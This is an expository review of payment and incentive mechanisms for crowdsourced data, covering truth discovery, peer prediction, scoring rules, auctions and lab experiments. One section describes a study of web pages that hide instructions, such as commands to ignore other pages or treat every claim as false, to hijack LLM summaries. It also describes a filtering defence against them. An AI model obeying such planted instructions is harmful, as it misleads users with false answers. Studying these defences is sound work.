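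People who measure correctly may leave long before most participants keep their phones in their pockets. Ann's expected gain of 3.25 cents disappears if 2.6 per cent of the other participants do so.

### Payments below zero

Jin and colleagues define a payment mechanism as one in which payments are never negative, but their formula can produce negative ones. In the example, the payment is negative when the mean squared difference is above 15.85/5, or 3.17. For two contributors at the threshold, each with a standard deviation of 1, this happens 21 per cent of the time with a single task and about 2 per cent with 30 tasks. A careless contributor with a standard deviation of 8 would owe the platform about $3 on average, and most crowdsourcing platforms can't collect such debts.

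If the platform pays zero instead of a negative amount, contributors no longer risk anything by being careless. Someone whose maximum standard deviation is 10 can measure carelessly at no cost. With a single task, they would still earn about 1.5 cents on average, because they sometimes land close enough to a careful reference contributor. They would therefore join even if their minimum standard deviation is 2 and Theseus was supposed to keep them out. Spreading each comparison over many tasks largely solves this problem, since with 30 tasks they would almost never be paid.

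Raising $b$ would also make negative payments rarer, but it would raise the entry threshold, because $b$ determines who joins.

### Other equilibria

Jin and colleagues prove that full effort by everyone below the threshold, with everyone else staying out, is an equilibrium. They haven't proved that it is the only one, although they report finding no others. In the worked example, it is easy to check whether another shared threshold $t$ would work. The person right at the threshold must expect to earn exactly zero, and with $a$ at 5 and $b$ at 15.85, they expect

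$$5.83 + 0.83t - 6.67t^2$$

cents, which is zero at $t = 1$ and at no other positive value.

But it can also be an equilibrium for everyone to stay out. A person who joins alone has no reference contributor, and Jin and colleagues don't define the payment in that case. If it is zero, joining alone takes effort and earns nothing. A platform could rule this out by promising a lone participant enough to make up for the effort. The equilibria with invented readings are harder to rule out. A proof that the model has only one equilibrium wouldn't exclude them, because the model doesn't include inventing readings as a choice.

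### Paying by weight or estimated quality

Jin and colleagues considered paying contributors according to their weights, a seemingly simpler rule because truth discovery already produces these weights as a measure of reliability. They decided against it because the resulting game is hard to analyse. A contributor's weight depends on the estimated truths, which depend on everyone's readings and weights, including the contributor's own. The expected squared difference between two readings is a sum of two terms, but there is no comparable formula for the weight to which this circular calculation converges.

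Weights also measure reliability only relative to the rest of the crowd. In CRH, a contributor's weight depends on their share of the total deviation. If 100 contributors all deviate equally, each gets a weight of log 100, or 4.6, whether they are all careful or all careless. A contributor could still gain weight by being more careful than the others, so paying by weight might work as a contest, but the platform would pay a careless crowd as much as a careful one.

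Peng and colleagues base payments on an estimate of absolute quality. They divide noise levels into intervals, for example 5 decibels wide, and treat each interval as a possible answer. They then use the Dawid-Skene method to estimate how often each contributor reports the right interval. If this share is $q$ and there are $m$ intervals, the contributor's payment is proportional to

$$\log m + q\log q + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{m-1}$$

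This quantity, from information theory, measures how much a report reduces uncertainty about the right interval. It is zero for a contributor who picks an interval at random. With two intervals and logarithms to base 2, an accuracy of 1 earns 1 unit, 0.9 earns 0.53, 0.7 earns 0.12 and 0.5 earns nothing. The formula gives a contributor who is always wrong the same value as one who is always right, so Peng and colleagues pay only for accuracies of at least 0.5.

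On the 4-cent task, a price of about 7.5 cents per unit would cover the cost of effort for someone with an accuracy of 0.9, while a guesser would earn nothing and nobody would owe the platform money. The payment uses all the contributors' data, so it depends less on luck than a payment based on comparison with one random person. But it works only if the Dawid-Skene estimates are right, which requires a crowd that is already reliable on average. If most people keep their phones in their pockets all day, the method will treat the lower interval as the true one and estimate a low accuracy for those who measure correctly.

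In the meeting-room experiment, one participant gave almost perfect readings throughout, another's were always too low, and a third's were accurate at first but gradually became less so. Peng and colleagues report that estimates weighted by quality stayed closer to the true noise level than a majority vote or a plain average did, especially when most participants were careless. The experiment tested the quality estimates but not the effect of the payments.

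Peng and colleagues tested the payments in a separate simulation, in which paying by quality gave the platform a higher profit than paying everyone the same price. The simulated contributors had fixed accuracies, so the payments couldn't change anyone's effort. They also assumed that the platform got the full value of the data when it paid by quality, but a lower value, depending on each contributor's accuracy, when it paid a uniform price, so the comparison favoured their method.

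Jin and colleagues object that the method isn't based on game theory and so can't deal with strategic behaviour. Peng and colleagues expect contributors to respond to payments, but they don't show that careful work is an equilibrium. In a 2018 extension, *Data Quality Guided Incentive Mechanism Design for Crowdsensing*, Peng, Wu and Chen describe a feedback loop in which the quality of past data determines the reward, and contributors adjust their effort on later tasks. They assume that effort changes little over a short time, although one of their ten participants slackened during a single experiment. If careful work is rewarded only in later rounds, a contributor who plans to leave has no reason to be careful in their last round.

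## Scoring each contributor against an estimate from the others

Theseus compares each reading with one from a randomly chosen contributor, so careful people can lose money through an unlucky draw. A platform can instead compare each reading with an estimate computed from everyone else's data, which is usually more accurate than any single reading. The estimate can also be a fitted line or curve, so contributors don't all have to measure the same thing.

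### The payment rule

Cai and colleagues developed this rule for a statistician who wants to estimate an unknown function $f$, such as how the noise level changes along a road. The statistician asks contributor $i$ to measure at a point $x_i$. The contributor spends effort $e_i$ and reports $y_i$, whose error averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma_i(e_i)$. The payment is

$$p_i = c_i - d_i\,\big(y_i - \hat f_{-i}(x_i)\big)^2$$

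Here $\hat f_{-i}$ is the function fitted to everyone's readings except contributor $i$'s, and the statistician sets the constants $c_i$ and $d_i$ separately for each contributor. In the road example, the platform could fit a straight line to the other readings and pay Ann according to how close her reading is to the line at her location.

As under Theseus, the truth cancels out of the difference, and the product of Ann's error and the fitted line's error averages zero. Her expected payment is therefore

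$$c_i - d_i\,\big(\sigma_i(e_i)^2 + g_i\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the expected squared error of the others' estimate at her point. Ann can't influence $g_i$, so her best effort doesn't depend on what the others do. Because effort has diminishing returns, exactly one level of effort is best, and it satisfies

$$2\,d_i\,\sigma_i(e_i)\,\sigma_i'(e_i) + 1 = 0$$

To get a particular effort $e_i$, the statistician solves this equation for $d_i$, which gives $-1/(2\sigma_i\sigma_i')$. This is positive because $\sigma_i$ falls as effort rises. The other constant is then

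$$c_i = d_i\,\big(\sigma_i(e_i)^2 + g_i\big) + e_i$$

which makes the expected payment equal to the cost of the effort and leaves the contributor no surplus.

For example, suppose Ann's standard deviation after $t$ minutes of care is $8/(1+t)$, or 2 after three minutes. A minute costs her 10 cents. She and four others measure the same quantity, and the platform wants three minutes from each. The formula gives $d$ = 5 cents. The average of the other four readings has a variance of 4/4, or 1, so $c$ is 5 × (4 + 1) + 30, or 55 cents.

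| Ann's minutes | Standard deviation | Expected payment (cents) | Cost of effort (cents) | Utility (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −270 | 0 | −270 |
| 1 | 4 | −30 | 10 | −40 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 14.4 | 20 | −5.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 37.2 | 40 | −2.8 |

If the other four make no effort, the variance of their average is 16 instead of 1, and Ann's expected payment falls by 75 cents in every row. Three minutes is still her best choice, but she now loses 75 cents by taking part. Effort is therefore a dominant strategy only for people who have already joined. Whether someone should join depends on how careful they expect the others to be.

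Cai and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal. The platform's combined cost, a weighted sum of estimation error and payments, is as low as if it could order each contributor to make a given effort and reimburse only the cost. The platform must still plan whom to hire, where each person should measure and how hard each should work, and the best plan can be computationally hard to find. But the payments can enforce any plan, so a nearly optimal plan gives a nearly optimal result. If the measuring points are fixed in advance, matching people to points is computationally easy for common estimators such as linear regression.

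### Which estimators qualify

The optimality proof requires an estimator whose expected squared error depends only on where people measure, where the platform needs predictions and how large the contributors' errors are, not on the unknown function itself. Linear regression, polynomial regression and some kernel methods meet this requirement.

The estimator must also work with one reading missing. Fitting a line takes at least two points, so the platform needs at least three contributors. With only one contributor, the platform has nothing to compare the reading with, so that person does as little as possible. If the platform will learn a true value later, it can treat that value as an extra, error-free reading.

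Ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero to make the estimate more stable, doesn't qualify directly. The shrinkage biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the unknown function, so the platform can't calculate the best plan and contributors can't calculate their expected pay. Cai and colleagues show that fixing the measuring points in advance and adding a payment term that cancels the bias on average solves both problems.

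CRH doesn't satisfy the condition either, because its weights depend on the readings. But the derivation of Ann's best effort holds for any estimate that leaves out her reading. A platform could therefore run CRH on the other contributors' data, score Ann against the result and still get the effort it wants from her. To set $c_i$ correctly, it would have to find $g_i$ another way, for example by simulation.

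### What the platform must know

To set both constants, the platform must know each contributor's effort-to-accuracy curve, which is the most demanding requirement. For example, it needs to know how much Ann's accuracy improves with each extra minute. Under Theseus, the platform instead sets one price for everyone and lets people decide whether to join.

Suppose the platform offers Ann the payment above but is wrong about her curve. If her true curve is $12/(1+t)$, she does best to work for 4.2 minutes, but even then she expects to lose 19 cents, so she stays out. If it is $4/(1+t)$, she works for only 1.5 minutes and keeps a surplus of 22 cents. Skilled contributors therefore gain if the platform underestimates them, which gives them a reason to do badly on any test the platform uses to estimate their curves.

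The derivation also requires that contributors report what they measured and that their errors are independent and centred on zero. The rule is therefore as vulnerable as Theseus to a crowd whose members all report the same made-up reading.

### When costs are private

In *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, Chen, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) study a platform that knows how costs are distributed in the population but not any one person's cost. Unlike Ann, their contributors already have accurate data, which the platform can verify. Their cost comes from disclosing something sensitive, such as body weight. People with unusual weights may want more money to reveal them, so a survey that buys only cheap data will be biased.

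The platform posts a menu of options, each with a price and a probability that the platform will buy the data. In one example, disclosing data costs half the population nothing, another quarter $4 and the remaining quarter $8. The platform can spend an average of $7 a person, which isn't enough to offer everyone $8.

| Option | Probability of buying | Price | Expected gain at cost 0 | At cost $4 | At cost $8 |
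|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $7.20 | $7.20 | $3.20 | −$0.80 |
| B | 0.8 | $8.00 | $6.40 | $3.20 | $0 |

People with a cost of 0 choose A, and people with a cost of $8 choose B. Those in between are indifferent and are assumed to choose A. The average spending is exactly $7. Because the platform records only four fifths of the people who choose B, it multiplies their weights by 5/4. If people with a cost of $8 weigh 100 kilograms and everyone else weighs 70, this gives the correct average of 77.5 kilograms. Buying only from the cheaper groups would give 70.

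The menu minimises the variance of the estimate for the worst possible relationship between costs and data. With a large budget, the buyer buys from everyone at a price equal to the highest cost. With a small budget, the probability of buying falls with the square root of the cost. With a budget in between, the buyer buys with the same probability from everyone with a low cost, and less often from the rest.

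This approach solves the problem of unknown costs only by removing hidden effort, as when people can refuse to be weighed but can't make the reading less accurate by being careless.

### Several buyers for the same data

Contributors can also sell one reading to several buyers. In *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2019) let each buyer offer payments of the form Cai and colleagues proposed. The contributor chooses effort according to the sum of the buyers' values of $d$.

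In this model, buyers offer too much, though one might expect each to offer too little and rely on the others. In equilibrium, a contributor's total payment just covers the cost of effort, so the more the rival buyers pay, the less one buyer has to. If buyer 1 raises its price to get Ann to measure more precisely, buyer 2's estimates for scoring the other contributors also improve. Buyer 2 then deducts less from their payments, so buyer 1 can pay them less. Buyer 2 has the same reason to raise its own price.

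As an example, we can apply their equations to five contributors who measure the same quantity for buyers that use plain averages and don't care how accurate their rivals are. With two buyers, the total price per squared unit is a third above the efficient level. If that level is 5 cents, contributors with Ann's original curve work for 3.4 minutes instead of 3. With four buyers, the price is four times the efficient level, and they work for 5.3 minutes. With five or more buyers, there is no equilibrium, because each buyer keeps raising its price in response to the others.

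If an equilibrium exists, there are infinitely many. When effort is unlimited, they all lead to the same effort but can differ in how the buyers split the payment, and one buyer could pay for all of it. When effort is limited, an equilibrium always exists, but the equilibria can also differ in effort. Westenbroek and colleagues prove that the result is never efficient if the buyers use linear regression. The problem disappears if each contributor sells to only one buyer.

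### Unpaid contributors who value the result

Some contributors, like the users of the air-quality map, are unpaid but benefit from an accurate result. In *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources*, Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2022) study how the accuracy of the result changes as more of these contributors join.

In the simplest case of their model, $n$ people measure one value. Each person chooses a precision $\ell$, which is one over the variance of their reading, at a cost of $\ell^p$. Everyone also bears a cost equal to the variance of the combined estimate, which is one over the total precision. In equilibrium, the cost of a little more precision equals the benefit to the person who supplies it:

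$$p\,\ell^{\,p-1} = \frac{1}{(n\ell)^2}$$

The table compares the combined estimate's variance under this equation with its variance if everyone supplied a fixed precision of 1.

| People | Fixed precision | Cost $\ell^2$ | Cost $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.585 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.126 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.013 | 1 |

With a cost of $\ell^2$, halving the variance takes eight times as many people instead of twice as many. With a cost proportional to precision, adding people doesn't reduce the variance. Once the total precision reaches 1, adding more costs a person at least as much as it gains them, so a larger crowd only divides the same total among more people. This case is realistic, because when someone averages repeated measurements, each additional unit of precision costs about the same.

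With 100 people and proportional costs, the crowd's total cost is 101, while the best possible arrangement has a total precision of 10 and a total cost of 20. Roussillon and colleagues prove similar results for general linear regression and for people with different cost functions. They conclude that studies relying on such contributors need more participants than standard formulas suggest.

### Learning what to pay

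Setting the optimal payments requires detailed knowledge of contributors, which a platform might try to learn as it goes. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for yes/no tasks that estimates the true answers from everyone's labels and adjusts the price after each batch.

For each label, the worker receives

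$$a\,(s - 0.5) + b$$

where $s$ is the estimated probability that the label is right, $a$ is the current price and $b$ is a fixed base payment. The method finds $s$ by *Gibbs sampling*. It starts with random guesses at all the true answers, then redraws them one at a time according to how well each possible answer fits the workers' labels and the other guesses. After many passes, $s$ is the share of the samples that match the worker's label.

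If the estimates are good, this works like a bonus for each right answer. Careful work is worthwhile when $a$ exceeds the cost of effort divided by the gain in accuracy, which is 10 cents on the 4-cent task. The platform doesn't have to check any answers, but careful work is now only an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy.

The estimates converge only if more workers are usually right than usually wrong and the product of $(2P_i)^2$ over all workers is at least $M$, where $P_i$ is worker $i$'s accuracy and $M$ is the number of tasks. For 100 tasks, the second condition requires four workers with an accuracy of 0.9 or thirteen with an accuracy of 0.6. Guessers each contribute a factor of 1, so adding more of them doesn't help meet it.

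Hu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling because the usual methods overestimate their own accuracy when the data are bad. After mixing random answers into real labels, they found that EM, the procedure behind Dawid-Skene, overestimated the accuracy of its results by as much as 0.45, although accuracy on these tasks can only range from 0.5 to 1. A platform that relied on such estimates would conclude that its workers were doing well and that it could cut their pay.

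A reinforcement learning program sets the price by trying different prices and learning from the rewards. The reward is the estimated value of the accurate labels minus the payments. The program chooses among four prices based on the previous batch's price and estimated accuracy.

They tested it on ten simulated workers who labelled 100 tasks per batch and were 90% accurate when they made an effort. One kind of worker always chose the most profitable strategy, another usually did, and a third gradually shifted towards strategies that had paid better. The table shows the requester's total utility per task over 28 batches.

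| Pricing method | Always chooses best | Usually chooses best | Learns gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 27.6 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
| Best simple rule based on estimated accuracy | 27.6 | 21.0 | 12.3 |
| Best price schedule found by trying 16,384 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Learned prices | 27.2 | 21.0 | 15.7 |

Learned prices made a difference only with the workers who learn gradually, beating the best fixed price by about a third. The other two kinds of worker respond to a given price in the same way every time, so a fixed price is close to ideal for them. The first column is also an easy test because even the lowest available price, 0.1, was enough to make effort worthwhile. Effort cost 0.02 per task in these simulations, so any price above 0.05 was sufficient.

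In a separate comparison, a worker's pay under this method depended almost entirely on that worker's own behaviour, whereas under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule it also varied with the other workers' accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. Pay also varied less by chance, because the method uses all the labels.

The program found a good policy in under 100 rounds of 28 batches, but at 1,000 labels per batch, that could mean more than two million labels. Workers could also try to manipulate the program, for example by slacking off to make it raise the price. Hu and colleagues prove that this is unprofitable if the available prices are far enough apart, because changing the program's choice then takes a larger drop in quality.

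### Selecting contributors when some copy

If the platform doesn't know what contributors charge, it can run a *reverse auction*, in which contributors bid to sell their data and the platform picks the winners. When some bidders copy others' data, the platform can first run truth discovery with copy detection on the bidders' past data, then judge each bid by its price per independent vote.

Suppose a platform wants two people to label a batch of images. Ann bids $4, Ben $5, Dee $7 and Cal $3. Cal's past answers suggest that he often copies, so his vote counts as only 0.28 of an independent vote. His price per independent vote is then $10.71, so Ann and Ben win even though he bid less.

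The platform pays each winner the highest bid that would still have won. This is $7 for both Ann and Ben, because Dee would replace either of them if they bid more. Neither can raise the payment by bidding more, and bidding less than their true cost only risks winning a job at a loss. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, provided that the platform fixes its estimates of copying before it sees the bids.

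The auction reveals what people charge, but it doesn't make them work carefully. Ann gets $7 whatever she submits, so once she wins, she has the same reason to slack off as under flat pay. The platform would notice only in later jobs, when her estimated accuracy fell. To motivate effort in the current job too, it would have to combine the auction with a payment that depends on the quality of the new data.

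### Web pages as contributors

Search engines and chatbots increasingly answer questions by summarising several web pages, and the people who write those pages want to appear in the summary. Some hide instructions in their text, such as a command to ignore all other pages. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) treats the pages as strategic contributors and uses inclusion in the summary, instead of money, as the reward.

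Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, judges each page in four steps:

1. A language model writes a draft answer from the other pages.
2. It splits the draft into single factual claims, such as "The Louvre is open on Tuesdays".
3. It decides whether each page supports the claim, contradicts it or takes no position.
4. It scores each page, drops those below a threshold and writes the final summary from the rest.

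Because the claims come only from other pages, authors can't choose which questions the system judges them on. Writing a separate draft for each page would be slow, so in practice the system randomly splits the pages into two groups and judges each group on claims from the other.

The score adapts Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. It measures how much more often two pages agree on the same claim than on different claims, and averages this over all the other pages. If a share $\pi$ of the claims is true, the expected score of page $i$ is

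$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i h_i \times \text{average of } \alpha_j h_j \text{ over the other pages}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of claims on which a page takes a position and $h$ is its informativeness. The average on the right has to be positive, so the other pages must be informative on average. Jiang and colleagues consider this a weak requirement, since search engines already filter out the worst pages. If it holds, honest and careful writing gives the highest expected score.

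Authors, though, care about being included, not about the score itself. With a fixed threshold, honest pages are reliably included only if there are enough claims for chance to matter little. In one experiment, honest pages scored 0.106 on average, against a threshold of 0.06. By the paper's bound, which is probably loose, guaranteeing such a page a 95 per cent chance of inclusion takes more than 6,000 claims, far more than an ordinary summary contains. If the probability of inclusion instead rises in proportion to the score, honesty is the best strategy even with few claims, as long as inclusion is valuable enough, but unreliable pages would sometimes be included.

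The main experiments used about 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers six topics including news and drugs. For each question, a language model wrote seven pages. Four were faithful versions of a reference text, one was correct but very short, one was deceptive, and one combined false information with hidden instructions. The table shows the percentage of summaries that gave the right answer.

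| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary of all pages | 25.1 | 15.6 |
| Prompt asking for majority claims only | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Summary of claims that most pages support | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3 | 77.1 |

Five of the seven pages were correct, yet the plain summary was usually wrong, presumably because the model followed the hidden instructions in one page. Much of the improvement may therefore come from removing that page before writing the summary.

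On Natural Questions, the four faithful pages averaged between 0.103 and 0.108, the page with hidden instructions 0.033 and the deceptive page 0.016. The short but correct page averaged 0.039, below the threshold. This follows from the formula, since a page that takes a position on fewer claims has a lower $\alpha$. Authors could therefore have a reason to write longer pages even when a short answer would serve readers just as well.

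In another test on ClashEval, four pages that contained no facts and told the model to treat every claim as false outnumbered the truthful pages. A rule that rewarded agreement with the majority scored these four at about 0.93 and the truthful pages below zero, and only 9.5 per cent of the summaries were right. Truthful Text Summarization scored the four pages very close to zero and got 74.2 per cent of the summaries right.

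However, the truthful pages' scores also fell, to about 0.03, because the average page was now less informative. Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 for this test; the earlier threshold of 0.06 would have excluded a typical truthful page too. A search engine that doesn't know how many pages are uninformative would have trouble choosing the right threshold.

Another test used 43 questions with real web pages, adding hidden instructions to one inaccurate page for each question. Truthful Text Summarization answered 65.9 per cent correctly, compared with 46.3 per cent for the plain summary. It separated truthful from deceptive pages less clearly than in the earlier test, as deceptive pages' scores averaged 0.047, just below the 0.049 of the weakest group of truthful pages.

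Pages that copy each other violate the method's assumption that errors are independent, so the system has to remove near-duplicates first. The method also can't identify a lone correct page when ten others make the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation, which requires information from outside the pages. The method cost about 7 cents per question to run, so they propose using it on a sample of searches to build up these reputations.

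The model assumes that authors value inclusion for its own sake. A company that wants the summary to recommend its amusement park during a storm gains little from being included if its page has to tell people to stay at home. Excluding the page can keep the company's false claim out of the summary, but the threat of exclusion gives the company little reason to write an honest page. The experiments tested the filter on pages written in advance, so no author could change a page in response to the scores.

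## How the payments fare with real contributors

Theory can rank the equilibria of an agreement rule by how much they pay, but experiments are needed to show which one people reach.

### The trick-or-treat game

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction rule. Mechanical Turk workers played a Halloween game based on a rule by Jurca and Faltings, which includes the original peer prediction method as a special case. In the story, a group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20 per cent of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70 per cent are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one random sweet. A clown then asks the children what they got, and pays each child based on that child's claim and the others' claims.

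A child who got M&M's has reason to think that the others did too, so honest claims are an equilibrium. After a tutorial and a quiz, players spent 20 or 30 rounds in a fixed group of three or four. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the group's earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which was between 10 cents and $1.50. 1,988 people played 861 games.

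The experiment compared four payment rules and a flat rate. Under the first rule, two players who both claim M&M's earn $1.50 each, two who both claim gummy bears earn $1.20 each, and players whose claims differ earn 10 or 30 cents. The second rule pays $1.50 for either kind of match and 10 cents for a mismatch. The third and fourth use groups of four and pay a player the most for agreeing with two of the other three. Under the third, a group that always gives the same answer isn't in equilibrium, because any player could earn more by switching. Under the fourth, such a group is in equilibrium but earns very little.

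| Rule | Average pay for honesty | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in the honest one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 cents | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% (all "M&M's") | about 5% |
| 2 | 98 cents | $1.50 | 36% (all "gummy bears") | under 4% |
| 3 | 91 cents | 80 cents, not an equilibrium | under 5% (three against one), 11% (random claims) | none |
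| 4 | 50 cents | 15 cents | under 2% | none |

Under the first two rules, many groups reached a collusive equilibrium without communicating. Players under the second rule chose gummy bears, probably because they were slightly more common, and some wrote in the exit survey that they had coordinated on them deliberately. Under the last two rules, most groups reached neither an honest nor a collusive equilibrium. More than half of the players under the third rule made nearly random claims, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. Players under the fourth rule earned an average of 57 cents, more than they would have earned by being honest.

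When players earned a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds of them told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting.

In the game, however, honesty takes no effort, because each player already knows which sweet they have. On the 4-cent task, contributors have to do some work before they have an honest answer to report. The setting also made collusion easy, because the same people met for many rounds, the screen showed the payment table, and the instructions presented false claims as acceptable. The flat-rate players, by contrast, played alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that future experiments should reshuffle the groups after each round and use tasks where honesty takes more effort.

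### Tests where people had to work

Agreement pay did better in experiments with real tasks. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) tested an earlier version of the peer truth serum on Mechanical Turk in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*. As Radanovic and colleagues describe it, workers counted objects after being biased towards a particular number. The serum pays more for a match on a less expected answer, so a worker whose count differs from the suggested number can gain by reporting it. Faltings and colleagues found that the serum could correct the bias and raise accuracy by up to 80 per cent.

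Plain output agreement also worked in some tests. Radanovic and colleagues cite an experiment in which Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one random co-worker improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching a known answer. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating people to classify website content, including bonuses, penalties, appeals to do the right thing and a personal message with a photo. According to Radanovic and colleagues, the schemes based on consistency between workers did best.

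These workers had no easy way to collude, which is probably why they didn't. The job was short, they didn't see each other's answers, and they couldn't know which default the others would choose. The correct count is the obvious choice for someone trying to match a stranger's count of the nouns in a list.

Radanovic and colleagues tested their version of the serum on students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. After each of three quizzes, students graded their classmates' answers using the correct solutions, and earned bonus points towards their own grade. The researchers divided the students into three groups and rotated the groups through three ways of awarding the points. They then compared the grades the students gave with those the teaching assistants gave.

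In the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and the payment rule made no significant difference. In the third, each student graded ten, and 6.9 per cent of the grades were wrong under the serum, compared with 10.5 per cent under output agreement and 12.0 per cent with a fixed number of points. The differences between the serum and the other two were significant at the 5 per cent level, though only narrowly for fixed points (p = 0.0497). These two results are weak evidence, because the third quiz had 46 graders in total and there were six comparisons over the three quizzes.

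*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews such tests and points out that many don't show how people respond to the payment rule itself. In most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, for example, participants are told only that honest answers will earn them the most. In one, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised and included some invented ones. People who received a small payment for each item they claimed to recognise claimed more of the invented ones. Telling them that honesty would maximise their reward removed almost all of this effect.

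The same message also brought people's stated generosity closer to their actual generosity. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people donating real money gave 44 per cent of their earnings, while people asked only what they would give said 77 per cent. With the message, the stated figure fell to 47 per cent. The message works with or without a formula behind it. It isn't strictly true, because honesty maximises the reward only if others are honest too. The review warns that participants may stop believing researchers who use it too often.

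In their experiment, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee avoided this problem by explaining the payments in full and not hinting that honesty was best. Participants had to identify which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Before answering, they could draw marbles from the true box, but had to do an extra unpaid task for each draw. One group earned a flat rate, another bet on the correct box, and a third bet on what other participants would say. Betting on others' answers increased effort and honesty compared with a flat rate, but betting on the correct box produced the most effort.

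The choice of reference contributors matters too. The review describes a study by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made ten forecasts each. Some earned more for accurate forecasts, and others for coming close to the forecasts of a separate team of experts with strong records. The two groups were about equally accurate, and people paid to match the experts were more accurate than people on flat pay. They may have assumed the experts would be close to the truth, so their best estimate of the truth was also their best guess at the experts' answers. The experiment supports using a few trusted reference contributors more than it supports pairing ordinary contributors with each other.

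### When a false report is an explicit lie

Some people give up money to avoid lying. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) cites a review of 90 papers, covering about 40,000 people in 47 countries, in which participants passed up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The paper tests whether a platform could use this reluctance to lie to steer people towards an honest equilibrium.

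Their laboratory game didn't pay workers for agreeing, but it also had an honest equilibrium and a dishonest one that earned the workers more. In each round, two participants played workers, and each had an equal chance of being an expert or a beginner. The workers reported their type, and a formula used the reports to set their tasks and salaries. A beginner's report didn't affect their own earnings, but claiming to be an expert normally raised the other worker's earnings by $2. Two beginners therefore earned $4 each if both claimed to be experts, and $2 each if both were honest. A third participant, who made no choices, earned more when the reports were true.

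In the experiment, 159 people at Texas A&M University played three practice rounds and then ten paid ones. In one version, the two reports had neutral names, "Option A" and "Option B". Both workers reported being experts in 60.8 per cent of cases, and both reported the truth in only 28.3 per cent, mostly when both were experts. In another version, workers had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". Typing these statements made the collusive outcome 39 percentage points less common and the honest one 36 points more common. The share of beginners who told the truth rose from 20 to 65 per cent.

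Brown and colleagues also added a third option, leaving the question blank, which made it slightly risky for a beginner to claim to be an expert. With neutral names, this reduced the collusive outcome by only 11 points, which could easily be chance. Explicit wording therefore had a larger effect than a small change in the payments.

This may help explain the trick-or-treat result, because Gao and colleagues avoided words such as "lying" and told players they could claim either sweet. A platform could ask contributors to state "I held the phone in my hand" before they submit a reading, but Brown and colleagues didn't test whether such statements make people work harder. A contributor who guesses on a yes/no question isn't knowingly saying something false, so reluctance to lie may not stop them.

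### Spot checks with and without agreement pay

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that a platform that can check some answers may do better using the checks alone than combining them with payments for agreement. Their argument concerns easy clues that contributors share, such as brightness in the earlier example where half the images are dark.

Suppose brightness is unrelated to the right answer, and the platform pays the $1 bonus, which makes care worthwhile if one answer in ten is checked. Suppose it also pays for agreement on the unchecked answers, using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule at 12.5 cents a point. If everyone else answers by brightness, Ann earns an average of 6.25 cents on each unchecked answer by doing the same, but nothing if she looks carefully, because her answers are then unrelated to the others'. To make up for this loss as well as her effort, the platform has to check about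 22 per cent of the answers.

Even if the platform required only that the careful equilibrium pay better than the one based on brightness, it would still have to check about 15 per cent of the answers. When the problem is a shared clue, paying for agreement makes the platform's checks less effective.

Designers of agreement rules have responded mainly by making honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues accept the concern that older rules could turn honest people into strategic ones. Their rule removes that temptation because default answers earn nothing on average. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, also aim to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, for peer prediction on a single question.

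This reply covers default answers but not brightness, which breaks the multi-task rules' assumption that the tasks look alike. It also relies on people choosing the equilibrium that pays best. Under Gao, Mao and colleagues' fourth rule, honesty paid more than three times as much as a shared default answer, but no group settled on honesty. The stronger case for agreement pay is that it works where the platform can't check anything, or where checking even one task in ten would cost more than the data are worth.

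Whether tasks are similar enough depends on the application. Radanovic and colleagues tested their serum in a simulation using four weeks of nitrogen dioxide readings and model estimates for 116 places in Strasbourg. The simulated sensors earned 6.8 points on average when all of them were honest, 2.3 when all of them merged four pollution levels into two, and nothing when all of them always reported "low".

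A sensor that reported at random while the others were honest earned about zero on average, but one such sensor earned 26.8 points. It stayed in one place, so its readings weren't interchangeable with those from elsewhere. When the simulation moved the sensors to random places every hour, the highest score for random reports fell to 3.7 points.

In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several payment rules on three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX. Rewards varied less under Correlated Agreement than under the other rules. But under every rule, effort raised a student's reward only slightly, because graders often disagreed.

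### Contributors who use a language model

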